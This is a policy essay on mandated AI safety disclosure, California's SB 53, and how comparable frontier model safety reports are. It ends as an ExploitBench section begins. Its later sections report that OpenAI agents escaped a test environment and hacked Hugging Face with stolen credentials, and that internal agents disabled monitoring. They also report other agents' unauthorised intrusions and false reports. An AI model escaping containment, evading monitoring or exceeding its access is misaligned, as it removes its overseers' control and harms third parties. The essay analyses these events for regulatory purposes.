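# Mandated AI Safety Disclosure Without Common Evaluation Standards: Does It Work?

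## How mandated disclosure is meant to work

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish or file information, but not to reach any particular level of safety. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) trace such mandates in the United States to the Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required accurate labels on food, and to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which required companies selling stock to the public to reveal their earnings and liabilities. California's SB 53 is one of the recent mandates for artificial intelligence. It requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but largely leaves the choice of tests to them.

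A disclosure mandate requires a company to reveal certain information but, unlike a safety standard, does not require it to reach a particular result. It relies on the people who read the information to press the company to change. Fung and colleagues describe the signal that reaches the company as ambiguous because the law does not specify whether, when or how the company should change anything.

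### The chain from publication to conduct

For a mandate to change anything, the discloser must publish accurate information, readers must be able to compare it with what other disclosers publish and must act on it, and the discloser must change its conduct in response.

Rollover ratings for cars show the intended sequence. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*, describe how American policymakers had government test results for each model condensed into a rating of one to five stars. The ratings were meant to lead buyers to choose safer cars, so that makers of top-heavy vehicles would lose sales and then improve their designs. The last step can be slow because, as Fung and colleagues point out, a car takes three or four years to design. Some makers also misread why buyers are leaving. A cereal company whose sugary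 brands are losing sales may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar.

Disclosers also change their behavior before anyone reads the disclosures. Food companies introduced healthier products well before the United States required nutrition labels, apparently because their managers predicted how shoppers would react. This makes mandates hard to evaluate, because a mandate can have an effect even if a study finds no reaction among readers, and a study that measures change only from the day the law took effect may miss most of it.

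Fung and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success that people often confuse. A mandate has *effects* when it changes what readers and disclosers do, but it is *effective* only when those changes serve the law's purpose. Suppose a nutrition label is meant to reduce heart disease. It has no effect if shoppers ignore it, and it has an effect but is not effective if they use it to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat.

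### Three supports

Lawmakers can strengthen the chain in three ways, and mandates differ a good deal in how many of them they include.

A *uniform format* is a form with fixed items, units and definitions that every discloser must fill in. It helps ensure that information is published, because an omission shows up as an empty box, and it helps readers compare disclosers by putting the same items side by side.

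A *common measure* is a shared method for producing a reported result, so that the same product gets about the same result whoever tests it. Without one, two companies can use the same format and unit to report numbers from quite different tests. Two reports are comparable, in the strict sense, when a difference between them reflects a difference between the things reported on.

*Outside checking* means that an auditor, an inspector or a regulator verifies what the company discloses. It protects accuracy.

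None of these directly protects the last two links, in which readers act and the discloser responds. Those links depend on whether readers have alternatives and whether their choices matter to the discloser.

The rollover rating has all three supports, since the government runs the tests itself. American nutrition labels have a uniform format but much weaker checking, so a standard label is poor evidence that its numbers are right. Drawing on a legal study by Lisa Heinzerling, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that when the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

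In *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the closing chapter of *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil argue that one condition for a workable mandate is agreement on how to measure improvement, which they say parents, teachers and officials lack for schools. They blame confusing measures for the poor record of American disclosures on workplace hazards and drinking water. But they also warn that simplification can erase important differences and that standardisation can discourage innovation. That warning matters for AI, where the tests are still changing.

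### Why sellers might disclose without being forced to

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the economic argument that honest sellers need no disclosure mandate. Economists call the result "unraveling".

In a simple example, five sellers have products worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to a buyer. Each seller knows its product's value and can prove it at no cost. Buyers cannot observe quality, so if no seller discloses, they offer the average value of $60 for any product.

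- The sellers at 80 and 100 do better by proving their quality, so they disclose.
- Buyers now know that a silent seller's product is worth 20, 40 or 60. They offer the new average, 40 dollars.
- The seller at 60 therefore discloses. The average among the silent falls to 30.
- The seller at 40 discloses. Only the seller at 20 is left, and its silence tells buyers exactly what it has.

Everyone except the worst seller has disclosed voluntarily, and buyers correctly read silence as bad news.

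The argument depends on all of its assumptions. If proof costs 15 dollars, the seller at 60 still discloses, because it keeps 45 dollars instead of the 40 it would get by staying silent. The seller at 40 stays silent, because it would keep only 25 dollars by disclosing and gets 30 by not doing so. Buyers then can't tell it from the seller at 20. If proof is free but buyers can't verify it, the seller at 20 can claim to be worth 100, like everyone else. Buyers learn to ignore these claims, and the price returns to 60.

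The third assumption is that buyers think hard about what a seller's silence implies. Suppose proof is free and reliable, but buyers do not do this and go on paying 50 dollars for an unlabelled product. The sellers whose products are worth 20 and 40 dollars both stay silent, and buyers overpay by 20 dollars on average.

People do seem to make this mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when they expect receivers to be too trusting. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Such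 feedback is scarce outside a laboratory, and there is hardly any for rare catastrophic harms.

A mandate solves part of this problem, because when the law requires every company to publish, readers no longer have to guess why one disclosed nothing. It does not make the companies' claims verifiable, which requires outside checking. Where the law lets companies choose the tests, they can still withhold results, and this is harder to spot than publishing nothing because readers cannot tell what other tests a company ran.

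### Two true numbers and a false comparison

Selective reporting means choosing which tests to run or publish based on how the results look. A developer can do this without making any false statements.

Suppose two equally dangerous AI models each have a true success rate of 20% on some harmful task. The first model's developer runs one test of 50 tasks and reports the score, which averages 20% with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 50). The second model's developer runs five independent tests of the same size and reports the lowest score, which averages 13.6%.

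The second model will typically look about a third less dangerous than the first, even though the two are identical. A single test has about a 19% chance of coming out at 14% or below, while the lowest of five tests has about a 65% chance.

An auditor who checked only whether each published figure matched a real test would pass both developers. A uniform format would help if it included the number of tests run, which an auditor with access to the developer's records could check. A common measure would help if it fixed how many runs count as well as which tasks to use. Longer tests also shrink the problem. With 500 tasks per test, the standard error drops to 1.8 points and the lowest of five results averages about 18%. But longer tests reduce only the effect of luck. A developer can also choose among different sets of tasks or different harnesses (the software, tools and settings used to run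 the model in a test), and adding tasks does not average out those differences.

### An experiment with labels on AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial market to test whether readers make better choices when the labels are true and everyone uses the same ones.

In one experiment, 330 people recruited online each faced 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin lesion was malignant, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. In each round, participants could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which economists call lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The pool refreshed after every round so that participants couldn't find one good system and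 keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system, which helped but could mislead, because a third of the lemons also scored high. A smaller group of 30, for whom nine out of ten systems were lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of each system's training data. With both scores, they could identify the good system with certainty.

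In theory, even a partial label makes the AI worth using in the group with six lemons. The experimenters assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins a round. Picking a system at random without a label earns 13.5 coins on average, so participants should avoid the AI. With the partial label, they can choose among the six systems that have a high accuracy score. Four of these are good and two are lemons, and picking one earns 19.5 coins on average.

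Participants benefited from the labels by avoiding lemons more often, though they handed over about as many decisions as before. With three lemons in the pool, they earned about 36 more coins per ten-round task than people who saw only names, or a little over one extra correct answer in ten. The gain was about 24 coins with six lemons and 8 coins with nine, the last too small to distinguish from chance.

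Complete information led to a larger gain, about 91 coins per task, but participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time still delegated only 58% of their decisions to it. Erlei and colleagues estimate that these participants lost around 20% of their potential earnings as a result, and suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

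This is decent evidence that a simple, imperfect label can help ordinary users, and that more information does not guarantee they will use it well. But the experiment tested only one part of the chain. The experimenters fixed the sellers' behaviour and prices and made every label true, so no seller could choose a flattering test or improve its product in response. In effect, the participants had all three supports from the start, so their gains are weak evidence of what users would get from reports in which each developer picks its own measure.

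### Who reads disclosures

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest criticism of the technique in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, they argue that most people find the flood of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. Shen and colleagues add that Americans taking out a federal home loan face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending, and that privacy policies require more reading than anyone could do. Better enforcement would not answer this objection, because even an accurate form does not help someone who never reads it.

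Supporters of disclosure concede much of this. *Full Disclosure*, which analyzes eighteen policies, finds that disclosed information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. Fung and colleagues had already observed that most American shoppers do not understand what "protein", "carbohydrate" or "calorie" means.

The usual reply is that ordinary consumers don't need to read the disclosures themselves. Journalists turn technical filings into stories, consumer magazines rank products, and large employers analyse hospital safety data and pass rankings on to their staff. Investors pay experts to read company accounts, and competitors and regulators read disclosures too. On this view, a long technical document can be effective even if only a few hundred people ever open it, provided they are the right people and others listen to them.

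The reply seems right but incomplete. It suits AI safety reports better than most disclosures, since hardly anyone would choose a chatbot by its score on a weapons test. But relying on intermediaries makes comparability more important. An expert can explain a difficult number but cannot recover a result that a developer left out, and can compare numbers from different tests only if the developers publish enough detail to adjust for the difference. Intermediaries also have their own interests. Fung and colleagues mention that a local environmental group may exaggerate a threat to attract members.

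Disclosure has a further limit, even when experts read it. In *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure is suitable only where it is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and leaving the choice to drivers, because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children and legislators would not accept that some communities should breathe more of it than others. Catastrophic risks from AI look like lead in this respect. They threaten many people who never chose the product, and a careful buyer does not protect those people by choosing a different model. Disclosure can still help by informing regulators, insurers or voters, though this is less direct than a label changing what a buyer chooses.

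### Compliance without the purpose

Shen and colleagues ask how a company can obey a disclosure law without serving its purpose. They study disclosure of training data, the material AI models learn from. Their main case is California's AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53 and requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the data they used. They find three gaps.

The term "specification gap" refers to the difference between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to publish. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their writing or photographs needs to be able to query the dataset. AB 2013 requires only a general description, such as whether the data include personal information, so a developer can answer fully and truthfully without telling that person whether their work was used.

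AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and has no provision for audits to check that disclosures are accurate. Enforcement would probably rely on California's general unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the transparency provisions. Developers also have a reason not to be candid, since admitting to the use of copyrighted work makes them easier to sue. Outsiders can rarely check what developers disclose about their training data, because a model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it. Safety tests can be easier to check, because a second party can at least rerun them if it has access to the model and the method.

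The impact gap occurs when accurate information changes nothing, or changes the wrong thing. Readers may have no alternative if every capable model is trained on much the same internet data. Companies may also adapt to the rule. After US law added sesame to the allergens that food labels must declare, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little. People with a sesame allergy then have fewer foods to choose from.

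By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents under AB 2013, while xAI, the developer of Grok, had sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. Anthropic's document was the most detailed. OpenAI's described its sources in phrases as broad as "publicly available data". Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright, or to change how anyone trains a model. The documents lack detail partly because committee amendments, made after objections about feasibility and trade secrets, reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".

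## California's frontier AI transparency law in its first year

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is mostly a disclosure mandate, under which large AI developers must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk. Unlike nutrition labels and rollover ratings, it also requires them to comply with what they publish. The state lists the topics the policy must cover but leaves the content to each company, so the state can enforce rules that the company wrote itself.

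### How the law came about

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate the largest AI models. The legislature passed his first, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law firm Goodwin (2025), in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

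After the veto, a working group of academics advised the state on what to do instead, and published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Legislature credited the group with "sound principles" in SB 53's opening findings. According to an analysis prepared for the Legislature, the bill was sponsored by three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The State Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate accepted the final version by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September. He presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

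### Which companies and which risks

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots.) The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The law can also bind a company before it finishes a model above the threshold.

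The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether anyone other than the developer can verify which companies the definitions cover.

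The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A frontier model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
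- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice falls outside this definition, however many of them it harms.

### What companies must publish or file

| Duty | Who must do it | When | Who receives it |
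|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones only | By the time of deployment | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
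| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The safety framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, the risks of using a model inside the company, and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The word "approaches" gives companies wide discretion. Read literally, it could allow a company that hires no outside assessors to satisfy that item by explaining that it relies on its own staff. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification.

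Most of the transparency report is basic information: the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the longer report that many developers already publish with a model.

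Two definitions limit how often a transparency report is due. A company must publish one for a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Under the law, a model is deployed only when the company makes it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no report, even if it is more capable than any model on sale.

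Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only the state receives

Models in internal use come under the confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The incident reports go to the same office. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

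- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

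The first three items require actual harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under the first item. The act's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, under which property damage from such a theft is enough.

SB 53 comes closest to a uniform format in its incident reports, which give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

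The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. In its first year, the law therefore gave outsiders no right to learn how many incidents companies had reported or which companies had reported them.

### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

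SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Without routine audits, the state relies heavily on employees to report false statements. The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly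 updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Whistleblowing provides an outside check, but an irregular one. It depends on someone noticing a problem and accepting the personal risk of reporting it, whereas an auditor examines a sample of claims whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The frontier AI law's whistleblower protections also exclude many people who might notice problems, such as engineers with no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law still covers them.

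A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or file a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue line, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't, because its penalty section covers only large developers.

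### A call for standardised reporting without a standard

In its findings, the legislature said that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

The duties that follow make reporting mandatory but do much less to standardise it. They prescribe no test or risk threshold and do not define an adequate assessment. For example, two developers might both have to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One might give the model a written virology exam, while the other might recruit novices and measure whether the model helps them with laboratory work. Both could publish truthful summaries under the same heading, and a reader still could not tell which model is more dangerous.

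SB 53 does leave room for a common measure later. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body agreed on a test for biological risk, developers would therefore have to address it, but they would not have to use it. Under the act, disclosures in line with industry best practices are "encouraged, but not required".

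The headings make it harder for a developer to leave out a whole subject, and they let readers see whether it involved outside evaluators. But the law does not require the details that would expose selective reporting, such as how many tests the developer ran. Summarising only the most reassuring test might count as a misleading statement, but someone would have to discover the other tests to show that.

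### The argument for leaving methods to developers

Supporters of this design say that nobody yet knows enough to specify the tests in law. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence now for better rules later. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The California Report first set out this approach, which it also called "trust but verify".

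The argument against setting rules too early is strong. If a legislature had fixed a test in 2025, every leading model might have passed it, or failed it, within a year, and developers would then have spent effort on a score that didn't distinguish one model from another. Developers can also train their models to do well on a fixed test.

The verification half of the argument fits the statute less well. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services incident reports to review and gives the Attorney General a right to sue, but it creates no inspection programme and does not require developers to let anyone rerun their tests. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is a first step, and write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November 2026 they wrote that the state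 still had to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

Their report draws on people close to the policy, who have practical knowledge but also a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, had co-led the California Report. He has since joined Anthropic, another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

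Disclosure without common tests also produces evidence that is hard to compare. If five developers report results from five different tests for three years, lawmakers will know what each company chose to measure, but they will not be able to pool the results or see which company's safeguards worked best. The record could still show which kinds of test were cheap to run, which failed to predict trouble, and which ones developers dropped without announcement. That would help lawmakers design a standard, but it falls well short of measuring risk.

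Separating standard tests from standard reporting of tests resolves much of the disagreement. A state could let each developer choose its own methods and still require it to list every test it ran, with the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the harness and the model version. This wouldn't make results from different tests comparable, but it would let an expert see how much the tests differed. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to require a common measure, but a uniform reporting format doesn't depend on settled science.

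### Holding a company to its own words

The first public dispute over SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

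In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had promised in a second framework to assign models to risk tiers, and that these tiers were missing for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. This allegation concerned missing information, whereas the February complaint was about a missing safeguard. OpenAI denied breaching the framework.

Both are allegations by an outside group, which cannot take them to court under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. But they show that disclosure can be useful without a common evaluation standard. Readers who cannot compare OpenAI with Google can still compare OpenAI's promises with its later reports, if those promises are public and specific enough to check.

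OpenAI's answer in February points to the weakness of this kind of check. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements but none for failing to follow a framework. Even so, the Attorney General would first have to establish what the framework required, and unclear drafting makes that harder. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to run a named test before every release and to withhold any model that scores above 20%, while another promises to "assess models using appropriate methods and apply proportionate safeguards". The first has told the public far more, but it can break its promise by missing a single test, while it is hard to see how the second could break its promise.

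The law's rule on changes is a partial remedy for vague frameworks. If a company replaces a precise promise with a vague one and the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so journalists and rivals can object. The rule does not help when a framework was vague from the start.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the law

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The Attorney General says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously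 unknown vulnerability. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot".

The legislature seems to have had this sort of event in mind, since it named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in its findings as possible sources of catastrophe. But the duties in SB 53 are poorly suited to the attack.

The transparency report is the law's main public document about a particular model, and OpenAI did not have to publish one for a model it was only testing. OpenAI's framework had to cover risks from internal use, and the company had to send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, but the public could read only the framework.

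It is also unclear whether the attack was a critical safety incident that OpenAI had to report. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining item, on deceptive techniques, applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, did so in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" that behaviour. OpenAI might argue that a test of hacking ability is meant to elicit hacking. The state could reply that the test was meant to elicit hacking of the targets inside it, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI and leave the test.

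A later disclosure fits the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is close to the subversion of monitoring that the statute describes, although the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

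### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. The complaint's opening eight-paragraph overview does not mention SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also describes one claim under each of the older laws. It reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, well below SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

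SB 53 is not one of the suit's two main claims, but it could still support the suit. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and violating another statute can count as unlawful.

OpenAI's public statements are central to the case. The complaint alleges that the company repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, secure environments strong enough to contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when training and experimenting with models, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. These are allegations, and when IBTimes UK reported on the suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

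OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Several features of SB 53 may explain why the state relied on older laws, though Bonta's office may have had other reasons. SB 53 does not prohibit unsafe testing, so the state would have had to show that the testing broke a promise in OpenAI's framework. Its ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk or a company's framework, and it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also provides few remedies besides fines. Under the older laws, the state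 can ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties under those laws might be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although a court could count violations quite differently.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

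The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, officials had to use ordinary investigative powers in the first major incident under SB 53 to seek facts that reports under the law had not given them.

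The complaint also uses OpenAI's more candid statements against it. To support the claim that the company knew the danger, it cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press, it also cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Such statements are useful to a state trying to prove that a company acted knowingly, but seeing them used this way may lead other developers' lawyers to advise publishing less about failures. Developers already have a similar reason to be vague about copyrighted training data. SB 53 limits how much they can withhold because they must still summarise their risk assessments and the results, though those summaries can be short.

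Private groups have used the same older law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs allege, citing press reports, that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. They also cite reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and other losses of control.

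Even if those reports are accurate, few of the events would clearly be critical safety incidents under SB 53, because most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. A low count in the Office of Emergency Services' first annual report could therefore mean that developers had few incidents, that they failed to detect or report them, or that hundreds of escapes did not meet that definition.

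## What frontier AI safety reports let a reader compare

Two system cards from the first week of September 2026 give readers an unusually good chance to compare developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Both contain much more detail than SB 53 requires, and the two companies ran some of the same tests.

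### One virology test, two reports

Both companies test whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses, using questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%.

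| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct | 58% |
| Score the company treats as notable | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts | 22.1%, the average expert |
| Safeguards during the test | The model could refuse; OpenAI then adjusted the score | Several scores in this group of tests come from an earlier version without safeguards |
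| Conclusion from all the biological tests | "High" capability | Treated as having "CB-1" capability |

Both models beat the average expert by a wide margin, and no plausible adjustment would reverse that. But the figures don't show which model is better at virology. With 322 questions, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 / 322), so a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The companies' own choices can also move a score by more than two points.

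One of those choices is how to treat refusals, since a model that declines to answer may or may not know the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, which separately tested a pre-release version of Astra, leaves refused questions out and gets 57.8%. OpenAI's two figures, 56% and 63%, imply that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, and leaving those out would give about 60%. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report scores from 56% to 63% for nearly the same model, depending on the method.

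The result of another OpenAI test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions on obscure practical knowledge that people usually learn by doing experiments, and OpenAI set the threshold at 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher one, which put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests for the "High" level. With raw scores, it would have been above on two.

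Software updates to a test can also change how models rank. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% in the old version, but Mythos 5 leads by 59% to 55% in the new one. Anthropic does not think these differences are meaningful for assessing risk, which seems right, but a regulator who ranked models by published score would have reversed the order of these two after the update.

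Readers also can't easily tell which version of Mythos 5.1 produced the 58%. Anthropic writes in its summary that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, but two pages later it writes that several scores on this group of tests come from an earlier version with the safeguards removed.

Both models meet Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, so the difference between the thresholds does not affect the verdict on either model. A weaker model that scored 25% would count as notable under Anthropic's threshold but not under OpenAI's.

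### Counting attempts

Both companies also use ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 "flags" for stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants.

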